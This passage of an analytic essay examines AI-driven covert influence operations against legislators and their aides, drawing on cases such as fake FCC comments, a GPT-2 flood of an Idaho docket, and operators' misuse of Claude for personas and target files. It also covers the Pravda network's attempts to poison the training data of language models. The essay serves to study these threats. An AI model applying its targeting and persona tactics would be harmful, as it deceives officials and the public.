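# AI-driven manipulation of decision-makers and their circles, and whether societies can absorb fabricated information

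## How officials are influenced and what AI changes

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion or decisions while hiding who is behind it. Governments, companies, political parties and hired firms run them, both at home and abroad. The best-known operations target the general public, but others target decision-makers, such as legislators, ministers and regulators, and the people they listen to.

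Artificial intelligence (AI) affects this old practice because a chatbot can now do much of the labour. It can work through everything a person has published, write in the voice of someone that person would trust, and keep a conversation going for days. People disagree about whether this makes officials much easier to manipulate, and about whether societies can cope with the extra fabricated information. The answers to both questions depend a good deal on how officials form their views.

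### How an official comes to a view

Some of the better evidence comes from the US Congress, where researchers have surveyed staff. A member of the House of Representatives may employ up to 18 full-time aides. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) describes how the most senior aides, the chief of staff and the legislative director, review information from constituents, interest groups and other sources, then recommend what the member should do, such as vote for a bill, oppose it or put out a statement. Anyone who can shape what those two aides believe therefore has considerable influence over what the member does.

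Their beliefs are often wrong, even without covert meddling. In August 2016 the three political scientists asked senior aides what their constituents thought about five issues, including gun control and the minimum wage, and compared the answers with opinion surveys. The aides misjudged opinion in their own districts and states on all five. Those with more contact with business and conservative groups did worse. In one experiment within the survey, aides considered letters from businesses more representative of constituents than letters from ordinary constituents. In another, designed so that no single answer revealed what an aide had done, about 45% had changed their opinion of a bill after a group donated to their boss's campaign. Only 101 aides replied, under a tenth of those the researchers approached, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

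Lobbyists often give friendly offices the research, political intelligence and legislative text that staff have no time to produce, rather than trying to convert opponents. Experts and journalists lend authority, since an official can cite a think tank's study or a newspaper's investigation but not a company's wishes.

Lawmakers' offices can rarely afford polls of their own district, so they gauge constituents' opinions crudely, by tallying letters and calls, holding town halls and following the local press. Aides say personal contact counts most. In a 2015 survey reported by the Congressional Management Foundation (2017), 94% of congressional staff thought that a constituent who came in person would have at least some influence on an undecided lawmaker.

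Colleagues and friends shape what seems normal to an official, though this is harder to measure. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues cite earlier work by Montgomery and Nyhan, who found that members of Congress who exchange more senior staff behave more alike than their other characteristics would predict. Perhaps staff bring their habits and assumptions with them when they change offices. Friends probably influence an official in much the same way.

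All of these people and bodies are intermediaries, meaning that they carry information or advice to the official. They attract covert operators because an official is wary of a stranger with an interest to push, but much less wary of her own aide's summary of what the stranger wrote.

### Telling covert manipulation from lobbying

An operation reported in September 2026 used most of these tools. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on misuse it found on its own chatbot service, Claude, describes a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. Anthropic's investigators linked the campaign with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates.

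One person ran about 300 fake influencer accounts. Each account was a persona, an invented identity with a name, history and style that the operator used to deal with real people. Having many personas repeat the same message is astroturfing, which means making a sponsored campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. The operator also copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and published state-written human-rights reports under that identity. This is called a false front, an invented or disguised organisation that lends credibility to a hidden sponsor's message. The operator wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the Emirates, and compiled personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament. Such files are the first step in personalisation, which means fitting a message to what is known about its recipient.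 Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony or the files reached their intended recipients.

Lobbyists also study legislators, draft speeches for others to give and recruit sympathetic people to speak. Three tests help to distinguish lobbying from manipulation: whether the official knows who is paying for or directing the message, whether the speaker is who he claims to be, and whether the facts are real.

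A registered lobbyist for a drug company can pass all three tests, even if her brief is one-sided. A professor who secretly takes the company's money and then writes an honest article fails only because the sponsor is hidden. An invented constituent who sends accurate figures fails because the identity is false. The test of false facts is the weakest of the three, because open lobbyists sometimes mislead and true stories often serve covert operators well. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines influence operations as covert or deceptive efforts to influence an audience, whether or not the message is true. The same approach makes sense here, although the law may draw the line elsewhere. A hidden sponsor or a false identity is enough to make a campaign covert manipulation, and false facts make it worse.

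### The stages of an operation

Investigators often divide operations into steps because a defender who disrupts one step can sometimes stop the rest. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, use ten phases, beginning with acquiring accounts, phone numbers and even offices, and note that not every operation goes through all of them. Six broader stages are enough to show where operations used to need skilled labour.

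1. Choosing targets took someone with long experience of a legislature, who knew which member could move a given bill and whom that member listened to.
2. Learning about the targets took researchers, less expert but slow, who read speeches, votes and posts one person at a time.
3. Producing material took writers at home in the target's language and culture, because a misused idiom or a repeated grammatical slip could expose the whole effort.
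4. Making contact took little skill if the operator only wanted volume, and a trained hand if the aim was to approach one wary person.
5. Sustaining contact took the most labour per target, since somebody had to remember what each persona had said and answer in character.
6. Measuring the result took almost no skill where clicks would do, but judging whether anyone had changed their mind took analysts, and even they were often guessing.

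Older operations avoided these costs by being crude. *IO Factory* (2026) recounts how they relied on bots, troll farms (offices full of paid commenters) and coordinated human operators, which could do little more than repeat slogans and fake popularity. Language models remove much of this constraint. In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues expected the models to make tailored messages cheap and to remove a clue that investigators often relied on, the same text pasted across many accounts.

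By 2026 Anthropic was finding operators who used Claude to write campaign doctrine, target databases and whole systems of personas, work that "would otherwise need a staffed program office". One China-aligned operator who knew no Arabic used Claude over several days to approach Uyghurs in Syria in the regional dialect and translate their replies as they came in. This use of AI affects the third, fourth and fifth stages together, which used to have the highest labour costs.

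Operators still made the decisions that mattered to them. In a Kenyan case, the operator chose the political message before using the model to produce more text and make it sound natural. The sixth stage has changed least. A model can build a dashboard of likes and views, but these were never good evidence that anyone had changed their mind.

### How far an operation spreads

Outsiders have the same trouble measuring results, so they mostly measure spread instead. The standard tool is the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo proposed in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* (2020). It uses observable evidence to sort operations by how many platforms and communities the material reaches and who picks it up. The examples below come from Anthropic's 2026 cases, most of which Anthropic rated on this scale.

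| Category | What it means | Example and rating from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| One | The material stays in one community on one platform | Batches of posts praising a Kenyan minister |
| Two | It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | About 70 invented news sites run by a French advertising agency |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms | The Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood |
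| Four | It leaves social media and mainstream media amplify it | Russian-directed broadcasts on a radio station in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | None |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None |

An older case seems to fit Category Six. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Goldstein and colleagues count this among the few operations with a traceable effect, because neither protest would have happened without the agency.

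The scale suits operations aimed at a large audience but is a poor guide to those aimed at a single adviser. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes also counting relationships and integration into communities. The Emirati case, for example, was rated Three because its accounts were active on several social media platforms. That rating does not show whether any of the 18 European legislators ever met someone the operator had prepared. An operation that won over one trusted aide might not register at all until a policy changed and somebody worked out why.

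### What it would mean to absorb fabricated information

A society absorbs fabricated information if its decisions and shared beliefs stay about as accurate as before, without too great a burden, even as the amount of fabricated information grows. That standard is not very high, as the congressional aides who misread their own districts show.

A society could fail to absorb fabricated information if officials decided differently because of invented evidence or invented supporters, and nobody caught it in time to correct the decision. It could also fail if people got worse at telling true from false, which includes refusing to believe things that are real. Goldstein and colleagues stress that an operation can fail to change anyone's view and still lead people to doubt credible sources. Defences could also do too much harm. If an agency shuts its comment page, or aides stop opening mail from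 strangers, they block many honest citizens along with the fakes.

A million fake posts that nobody reads would not count as a failure to absorb fabricated information, nor would a forged picture that fools thousands of people for an afternoon but doesn't change what they do.

### Two precedents from before the chatbots

US federal agencies must invite public comments on proposed rules and consider the relevant ones. The process is not a vote, though campaigners often treat it as one.

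In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press that a campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted millions of the fake comments in favour of repeal. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* reported that some 8.5 million used real people's names and details without their consent. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reported that another 7.7 million or so apparently came from one college student in California.

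The industry campaign clearly hid its sponsor and used false identities, so it fails both tests. But according to Law & Crime, the Attorney General did not find that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had broken New York law.

Many of the comments came from a primitive technique in which a program swapped near-synonyms into a template sentence. With eight slots and three choices for each, one sentence yields 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. The text looks varied to someone reading a handful of comments, but researchers could pick out the fakes afterwards by using a computer to find the repetition across all of them.

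Two years later a Harvard student removed that clue. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss (2019) trained GPT-2, a small, freely available language model, further on earlier public comments and had it write comments on Idaho's proposal to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. His program submitted 1,001 comments in four days in October 2019. He stopped once they made up more than half of the total (55.3% of 1,810) and then withdrew them. He also asked 108 people to distinguish a sample of the machine's comments from human ones. After some practice on easier examples, they were right 49.63% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. He described himself to the Harvard Gazette (2020) as "a very novice coder".

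The 1,001 comments made up more than half of the Idaho docket because it had only 809 others. They would have been a tiny share of the FCC's 22 million, which suggests that obscure proceedings are easier to flood. The FCC did repeal the rules, by three votes to two, but no one can tell from the number of fake comments whether they influenced any of the three commissioners who voted for repeal. It is also unclear whether later campaigns, including some in California, changed any decisions.

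Three views of the danger start from roughly these facts. *AI and Political Lobbying* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023), published within weeks of ChatGPT's release, argues that AI could cheaply work out whom to approach and what to say, which only experienced lobbyists used to know, and so make covert lobbying cheap too. A second view is that fabricated material wears down trust faster than institutions can adapt, whether or not any particular operation succeeds. Sceptics think the danger is overstated, because it remains hard to get attention and access and to persuade people, however easy text becomes to produce.

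## The case that AI makes covert lobbying cheap

In *AI and Political Lobbying*, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders worried about a system that would pick out a few people in a legislature and try to influence each of them by whatever means was most likely to succeed. They were less worried about a flood of machine-written letters, since platforms were already getting better at removing fake accounts. Most of what they describe would be lawful if a registered lobbyist did it. A covert operator would follow the same steps under a false name or through a front.

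### From a map to a message

*How AI Could Write Our Laws*, a longer essay from March 2023, describes political relationships as a graph in which legislators and lobbyists are points, connected by lines that carry messages and campaign contributions. A model trained on enough past cases could estimate, for instance, how likely a contribution of a given size is to change a legislator's vote on an amendment. Open societies publish much of the data it would need.

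Proponents of this case cite work by the political scientist Amy McKay as evidence that the results of lobbying are predictable. She studied 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that the Senate Finance Committee considered in 2009, along with the positions and donations of 866 lobbying groups. Some lobbyists' comments had gone straight into amendments, and amendments did better when their backers had given money to senators on the committee. This is decent evidence that the effects of lobbying follow a pattern, but weaker evidence that a machine could predict what will work on the next bill, because it comes from one committee's work on one law.

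The next step is to choose a target. Everybody is already trying to reach the most powerful members, so Schneier and Sanders suggest looking for one who has influence with the leadership but a low enough profile that few others compete for her attention. The best target changes as the bill moves. It might be an undecided committee member at first, then someone in the majority party as a floor vote approaches.

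The system then looks for whoever influences that legislator, such as a public interest group or a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). The operator can give the group money or aim advertisements at its members without ever contacting the legislator.

Last, the operator tailors the message to the listener. Such a message can hide the sender's interest well, as a case from before chatbots shows. A 2013 Massachusetts bill to limit the commercial use of schoolchildren's data appealed to privacy campaigners. According to *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, Microsoft's lobbyists were behind the bill and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

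Schneier and Sanders think targeting and writing are dangerous only in combination. Comments and articles "only get you so far", and identifying the right people does not persuade them. Experienced lobbyists can do both, but they are scarce and expensive, and they tend to stick to one state because law and procedure vary so much. Software could work in fifty states at once, and *Defending against AI Lobbyists* adds that it might find approaches that human experts would not recognise. In January 2023, Schneier and Sanders thought that ChatGPT could already do the writing and that precise targeting was still missing.

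### The shortage of time

Even a well-aimed letter has limited power to persuade. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from before ChatGPT, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argues that a lack of time for personal interaction has held persuasion back. She says short contacts with strangers do little, pointing to the small measured effects of political canvassing, and notes that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. She also argues that because our ancestors had a lot to lose from being easy to manipulate, evolution has probably left few easy tricks for a stranger to use.

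She thinks friends and partners likely sway people much more than media campaigns do, although good data is hard to get. Campaigns could always buy advertisements for a million people, but they had no way to provide each person with an opinionated friend.

A chatbot might come close to being that friend. If so, AI would matter even if it were no more persuasive per hour than a person, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests it can be more persuasive. Barnes imagined a companion persona that, after some months, would form an emotional bond with about half the people who tried it and affect their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic partner would. She gave a 30% chance that developers could build one at least a year before AI becomes capable of long-range strategic planning, and called her numbers "very made-up".

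Her example involves people who choose to talk to a chatbot and keep coming back. A legislative aide who thinks she is writing to a policy analyst has not chosen to talk to a chatbot and may not have time to correspond, so the argument probably applies only partly to the aide.

### Counting the hours

Suppose an operator wanted to keep up with 20 people around each of the 535 members of Congress, or 10,700 people in all. Spending half an hour a week with each would take 5,350 hours a week, or about 134 people working 40 hours each.

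The cost depends on who those people are. Barnes uses a price of $20 an hour for somebody to chat with. A policy consultant charges about $500, according to YesPress' *Fed10 Turned Lobbying Into Software* (2026), a flattering profile of a lobbying start-up.

| Campaign | Hours a week | Full-time workers | Yearly cost at $20 an hour | Yearly cost at $500 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 535 legislators, 20 contacts each | 5,350 | 134 | $5.6 million | $139 million |
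| 10 legislators, 20 contacts each | 100 | 2.5 | $104,000 | $2.6 million |

Barnes cites an estimate that Russia spent $1.25 million a month, or $15 million a year, on the Internet Research Agency's campaigns around the 2016 election. That budget would have covered all of Congress at the cheap rate but fallen far short at the expensive rate. The expensive rate is probably closer to what the job needs, because an aide who handles tax policy will not keep writing to someone who knows nothing about tax. A well-funded state could therefore always pay for the hours of work, but expertise was harder to buy.

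The second row is a problem for the simplest version of the argument. A close vote may depend on ten members, and two or three skilled people could already handle those members' contacts without AI. So for the narrow campaign that Schneier and Sanders describe, AI mostly helps people who could never have hired such a team.

Software can hold all 10,700 conversations at once, keep a record of each and use detailed information about tax law in every one. People would still have to supervise, but about seven could run the campaign if they reviewed one conversation in twenty, at the same half an hour each. Secrecy would be easier too, since a staff of seven is less likely than a staff of 134 to include someone who talks to a journalist.

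The calculation assumes that 10,700 busy people will reply to a stranger, and that half an hour a week is enough to earn their trust without meeting them. It also leaves out any spending on donations, travel or dinners, and the risk of detection. If one contact in a thousand became suspicious each week and reported it, the operator would face ten or eleven reports a week, and people around the same legislator often know one another and can compare notes. Making conversation cheaper does little to solve most of these problems.

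### Why go through other people

An operator might still target a legislator's aides and friends rather than the legislator herself, because a claim loses its origin as people pass it on. For example, if a fake persona posing as a researcher tells a lobbyist that a bill would close three factories in her district, the lobbyist might mention it to an aide, who then writes in a briefing that local employers expect closures. Neither the lobbyist nor the aide has lied to the legislator, but she never learns that the claim came from someone who doesn't exist.

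Repetition makes this worse. Suppose the aide first puts the chance that the closures are real at 20%, and treats each person who mentions them as evidence that is three times likelier if the story is true than if it is false. Three independent people multiply the odds by 27, so her estimate should rise to about 87%. But if all three heard the story from the same persona, they count as one source, and her estimate should be about 43%. The gap comes entirely from her not knowing that her sources are connected. This false impression that many independent people agree is called synthetic consensus, and inside one office, three people repeating a story may be enough to create it.

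Nobody seems to have tested this on real legislative staff. With the indirect route, the operator also loses control of the claim once the first contact passes it on. The lobbyist may forget it, garble it or call one of the factories to check it.

Disclosure rules do little to hinder covert lobbying. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) reports that influencers, paid grassroots campaigns and former lawmakers who advise clients on strategy mostly go unreported in federal lobbying disclosures. A covert campaign that used the same channels would be hard to distinguish from lawful ones.

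### Lobbying software in 2023 and 2026

An early test of a language model as a lobbyist was not very impressive. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 summaries of bills in Congress and companies' descriptions of their business, and asked whether each bill was relevant to the company. The model was right in 75.1% of 485 cases. Always answering "no" would have been right in 70.9%, or about 20 fewer cases. The model was also overconfident. It was right in 79% of the 433 cases where it rated its confidence above 90 out of 100. Nay was more interested in the improvement over the previous model, which was right in only 52.2% of cases.

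The model also drafted letters to the bills' sponsors. Writing for Alkermes, a drug company, it first warmly endorsed a bill that would have Medicare negotiate drug prices, a position a drug company's lobbyist would be unlikely to take. Nay then told it to seek higher profits for the company but to give broader public reasons. In the next letter, the model asked that negotiated prices reflect the cost of research and marketing, and appealed to fairness. Both letters were in the company's own name, so the second would have been ordinary lobbying with a disguised motive. Nay did not measure whether either letter would persuade anyone.

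By 2026 companies were selling most of this as a service. Y Combinator (2026), a start-up investor, lists Fed10 as a legislative consulting firm "staffed by AI agents". According to YesPress, Fed10's software reads every bill in Congress and the fifty state legislatures, well over 100,000 in a busy year. It assesses whether each one threatens a client, drafts an amendment and works out whom to call and what to say. PolicyPage offers one-page briefs tailored to the district of the Florida legislator a client is about to meet. It markets them to groups that cannot afford the usual $5,000 a year for legislative software. A lobbyist writing on GovBuddy's blog (2026) recommends using AI to find legislators who tend to sponsor bills together, a sign of informal coalitions.

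These accounts are promotional, and none shows that the software changed a vote. But they describe software that covers most of the steps Schneier and Sanders laid out, at prices small organisations can pay.

Academic work has gone further on choosing targets. In *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, Helm, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a model of each member from their Twitter posts. They asked every model the same 20 questions about a bill and placed members with similar answers close together on a map. After the House voted, they gave each senator a "flip score", which is high if the senator is close on the map to a House member of the same party who voted against the party line.

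In the fitted trend across four bills, the share of senators crossing party lines rises from about 10% at the lowest score to about 32% at the highest. The paper suggests that lobbyists, activists and constituents concentrate on the senators with high scores.

The method predicted votes overall no better than assuming that everyone follows their party, with a median accuracy of 0.87 against 0.88. It is more useful for finding possible defectors, since even a one-in-three chance helps someone decide which offices to call. However, the evidence covers only four bills, and the score works only after the House has voted. It also doesn't identify who could influence the possible defectors. Helm and colleagues used a small language model and only tweets, so a better-funded team with a current model could probably do better.

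Kat Cammack, a Republican congresswoman, has claimed that the Chinese government already runs such twins of every member of Congress. Garely points out in *Has China cloned your congressman?* that she offered no evidence. However, leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy do describe profiles of American lawmakers.

### Insiders and cash

Schneier and Sanders concede that the best strategy still needs money and insiders, "people who can walk the halls of the legislature". Software can work out who should receive a campaign contribution, but somebody has to pay it. Nay likewise thinks that donations arguably matter more than any of the writing tasks he tested.

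Y Combinator's *Locke* introduces a lobbying start-up that uses AI agents to analyse legislation and draft proposals. The company looks forward to a future where government support depends on "what you make, not who you know", but it still employs human lobbyists.

This concession seriously weakens the idea that a lone amateur with a chatbot could capture a congressional committee, but it does much less to weaken the idea that a government or a large industry, which already has money and friends in the capital, could run far more covert campaigns on the same budget. Schneier and Sanders expected the powerful to gain most, and still do. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025), a review of their later book, quotes their view that AI "will tend to concentrate political influence among the powerful elite" unless democracies act to prevent it. A covert operator can also try to work through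 insiders, as the Emirati operator did by writing testimony for people who could already speak at the UN.

Access is also easier to get outside Washington, and influence takes less money. *How AI Could Write Our Laws* points out that the average seat in state and local races costs tens of thousands of dollars instead of millions, so one donor can have a lot of influence. Having to learn each state's rules and players has helped keep outsiders away, but software is good at that kind of work. If AI does make covert lobbying cheap, it will probably affect state legislatures and city councils before Congress.

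## The case that fabrication wears down trust faster than institutions adapt

Fabricated material can do damage even if nobody believes it, unlike covert lobbying, which works only if somebody believes the operator. People judge what others think, and what is true, from rough signals, such as how many constituents wrote in, whether a recording sounds like the senator, or whether strangers with little in common agree. Once those signals are easy to fake, a sensible person gives them less weight and ends up worse informed, even if she is never fooled.

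Fakes can also help people who have something to hide. A politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake, and more people will find that plausible if they know fakes are common. This advantage is known as the liar's dividend.

### How letters lose their value

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that the public opposes a new rule. If it does, there is an 80% chance that her office will receive a flood of angry letters. If it doesn't, there is still a 10% chance, since a small group can send many letters. When a flood arrives, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, raises her estimate to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 89%.

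Suppose anyone with a chatbot can produce such a flood, so the chance of one appearing when there is no real opposition rises from 10% to 60%. The same letters then raise her estimate only to about 57%.

If she doesn't know about the fakes, she will put the chance that constituents are angry at 89% when she should put it at 57%, which is ordinary deception. If she does know, letters from constituents who really are angry raise her estimate by only 7 percentage points, instead of 39. Even if she knows exactly how common the fakes are and always goes with the likelier answer, she will be wrong 40% of the time, up from 15% without them.

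These numbers are invented, and they probably overstate how informative the original letters were. Congressional aides misread their constituents long before chatbots, and an office that learned little from its mail has less to lose from fabricated letters. The official could look for better evidence, but polls are usually unavailable, so she would probably rely more on people she already knows. That would make those people more attractive targets for covert lobbying.

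### AI swarms and false agreement

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal Science in January 2026, presents a detailed version of the argument. Its 22 authors include the journalist Maria Ressa and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. Their main concern is AI swarms, which are made up of many AI-run personas that coordinate, remember and adapt with little human direction.

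Older bot networks posted on a schedule people set, and investigators could catch them because the accounts behaved too much alike to be independent. In a swarm, each persona keeps its own history and manner, so a hundred of them could push the same claim in a hundred different ways, across several platforms, and change their approach as people respond. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to test many versions of a message, keep whichever works best, and stay in a community long enough to shift how its members talk.

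Much of this is a forecast. Researchers have built systems that give language models memory, planning and ways to communicate with one another, but the paper gives no example of a complete swarm running an influence operation. Even the large Emirati campaign had a person running its personas.

Swarms of AI personas could fake a consensus on a much larger scale than a rumour in one office. They would exploit people's habit of treating agreement as evidence, which usually serves them well. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Add 20 personas that always back the wrong answer, and the majority will be right only about half the time, even though five in six participants are still real people who are as well informed as before.

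Real crowds are less than 98% accurate because people follow the same news and make the same mistakes, so there is less accuracy to destroy. But a swarm could do more than add votes. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think more than to evidence. They also think a swarm could plant a claim in communities that normally disagree, so that it seems to have support across the political divide. If real people then repeated the claim, it would gain some of the popularity that the operator had faked.

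### The harms they predict

Schroeder and colleagues call their predictions "conditional claims", which depend on whether platforms and advertising markets keep rewarding coordinated messages from unknown sources. Some of the harms require people to believe falsehoods. For example, a swarm could send each community a different story, making it harder for them to agree on anything.

Other harms don't depend on people believing the fabricated content. Thousands of personas could harass a politician or journalist until she leaves public life, before anybody establishes that her critics aren't real. People who suspect that machines wrote much of what they read may retreat to private groups or accuse real users of being bots. The operator of a fake campaign might even welcome being caught, since news of the campaign also spreads doubt. If platforms and readers then fall back on follower counts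 and verification badges, celebrities and established politicians will gain attention at the expense of ordinary citizens. In the most extreme case, a steady campaign to cast doubt on courts and election commissions could make it easier for a government to postpone an election or reject its result.

Some evidence suggests that operators have begun contaminating the text that developers use to train language models, another of the predicted harms. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and attract few human visitors. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the sites are meant mainly for the software that collects training text. This is decent evidence of an attempt, but weaker evidence that chatbots have absorbed the material or that anyone has made a worse decision because of it.

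Evidence from before chatbots is less alarming. Only 1% of users saw 70% of the content from the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI could remove the cost and speed constraints of human staff. That may be right, but it concerns what a better operation could do, since this one apparently didn't change how people voted.

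They also mention trends in the other direction. People are becoming more sceptical of unverified material, and some are turning back to news outlets that answer for their mistakes. Platforms would lose money if users left in large numbers, so they have a reason to step in, though perhaps only enough to keep people engaged.

### Why institutions might fall behind

The best-supported reason to doubt that institutions can adapt as quickly as fakes improve is that checking takes more time and effort than fabricating. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) gives two examples. In January 2024, robocalls in a synthetic version of President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters, urging them to save their vote for November instead of using it in the primary. Tracing the caller took a forensic investigation across several states.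 In March 2022, a crude fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, calling for surrender. People debunked it quickly, but his government had to spend time on a rebuttal in the first weeks of an invasion. In both cases most of the effort fell to the defenders, though the fakes were exposed.

Public offices have a similar problem with paperwork. Even without AI, activists sent Maricopa County, Arizona, so many public records requests after the 2020 election that it had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. Agencies often have a legal duty to deal with whatever arrives, and the effort of writing a request or comment used to keep the number roughly within what staff could read.

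Agencies can use AI to sort their mail, but this helps less as the number of fakes grows. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of fake comments and mistakenly blocks 5% of real ones. With 1,000 of each, 950 real comments and 100 fakes get through. If the number of fakes rises to 20,000, then 2,000 get through, and about two-thirds of what staff read is fake. To get back to 100, the filter would have to catch 99.5% of fakes, and making it that strict would probably block many more real comments.

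Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect overloaded agencies to turn to barriers, such as complicated forms or paid priority channels. These would deter some spam from fake citizens, but they would also favour people with time, money and lawyers. Real citizens could then have less influence than registered lobbyists. The Maricopa case supports only the first half of this prediction, that a flood can take staff away from other work.

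Another reason is that legislatures and courts move more slowly than companies release products. The New York Attorney General's findings on the fake net neutrality comments came out in 2021, well after the vote the comments might have affected. It is harder to show that institutions will stay behind. Some people argue that societies adapt without central planning by developing new habits and rules of thumb about whom to trust, as they did with the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues answer that with AI, societies have only years to make an adjustment that used to take decades. That is plausible, but they don't measure how fast institutions are adjusting now.

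Each defender also tends to see only part of an operation. A platform sees accounts and posts, an AI company sees its own customers' requests, and a legislator's office sees a letter or a visitor. That is why Anthropic could see what the Emirati operator prepared but not whether it arrived. Borders make this worse. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a large expert survey, points out that most current legislation works within countries, while disinformation crosses between them. Defenders could reduce this fragmentation by sharing what they know.

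The hardest obstacle to remove may be that some of the people in charge benefit from manipulation. Schroeder and colleagues describe domestic political elites as among the most prolific sources of manipulative information. Platforms also have mixed motives, because fake accounts can inflate the activity figures their revenue depends on. There is evidence that politicians and governments run manipulation campaigns, but the claim that they will therefore block effective rules is an inference about their motives. That inference is stronger where one party controls the regulator and weaker where rival parties fear each other's fakes.

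Schroeder and colleagues doubt that honest groups could respond by running swarms of their own. Outrage and fear often spread better online than careful argument, and an honest group cannot pretend to be a crowd of strangers. The researchers propose several remedies, including continuous detection and stronger proof of identity, but concede that operators will keep adapting to whatever defenders build.

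### What a panel of 272 experts thought

A large survey gives some idea of how widely AI specialists share these worries. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

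One of the risks was "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", on which 96 of the experts claimed expertise. When the whole panel picked up to three risks that worried them most over the next five years, 22.1% included it, placing it third behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and the concentration of power (23.5%). Three picks spread evenly would have given each risk 12.5%. A separate risk, the loss of a shared sense of reality, got 21.6%. The panel also judged the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications, extremely vulnerable to disinformation and influence.

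For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to prevent it. On the scale MIT FutureTech published with the results, catastrophic harm to democratic norms means global democratic collapse or lasting authoritarian rule, while election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns count only as "minor".

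The 5% figure is hard to interpret, though. Losses of more than $100 billion also counted as catastrophic, and the experts had to use the most severe level if several kinds of harm were possible, so some may have been thinking of financial losses rather than damage to democracy. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may also be reluctant to leave one almost empty.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The panellists were AI risk specialists rating risks in their own field, and they may worry more than other experts. They had no record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. About 79% of them came from Europe or North America. The category also combines surveillance and censorship with disinformation, so the 22.1% doesn't measure how many were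 worried about fake constituents or false experts in particular.

ADAPT Centre's *Experts Warn of “Disinformation Explosion” Fueled by AI, ATHENA Project Finds* (2025) reports a smaller survey of 27 European experts, who expected foreign information manipulation to grow exponentially within three to five years. However, the harm will not necessarily grow in proportion, especially if people ignore most of the manipulation.

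The specialists disagreed widely in their written comments on the larger survey. One thought that "programmers, CEOs and ministers are just as vulnerable as end users". Another expected access controls and transparency requirements to reduce the danger considerably. A third, commenting on the separate risk of inadvertent falsehoods, suspected that the extra harm is limited because people already follow few sources and pick up misinformation from mainstream ones such as television news.

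## The case that the danger is overstated

Some researchers who study media and politics think these worries are exaggerated. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) examined the common fears that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader. They argued that none of these changes would matter much, because people have limited attention and most have little appetite for misinformation.

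### Attention and demand

More misinformation changes what people read only if they couldn't already find as much as they wanted. Before chatbots, false stories were already free, plentiful and mostly unread, and a small group of very active users consumed most of them. Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that these users had no special access but went looking for the stories, often because they were strong partisans or distrusted institutions. Conspiracy theories are easy to find in most countries but more popular in corrupt ones, which also suggests that demand matters more than supply, although more of the theories may be true in corrupt countries.

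This argument works best for material that people choose to read. An aide who opens constituents' letters doesn't want fake ones, but her job is to read what arrives, so an operator who sends more letters will take up more of her time.

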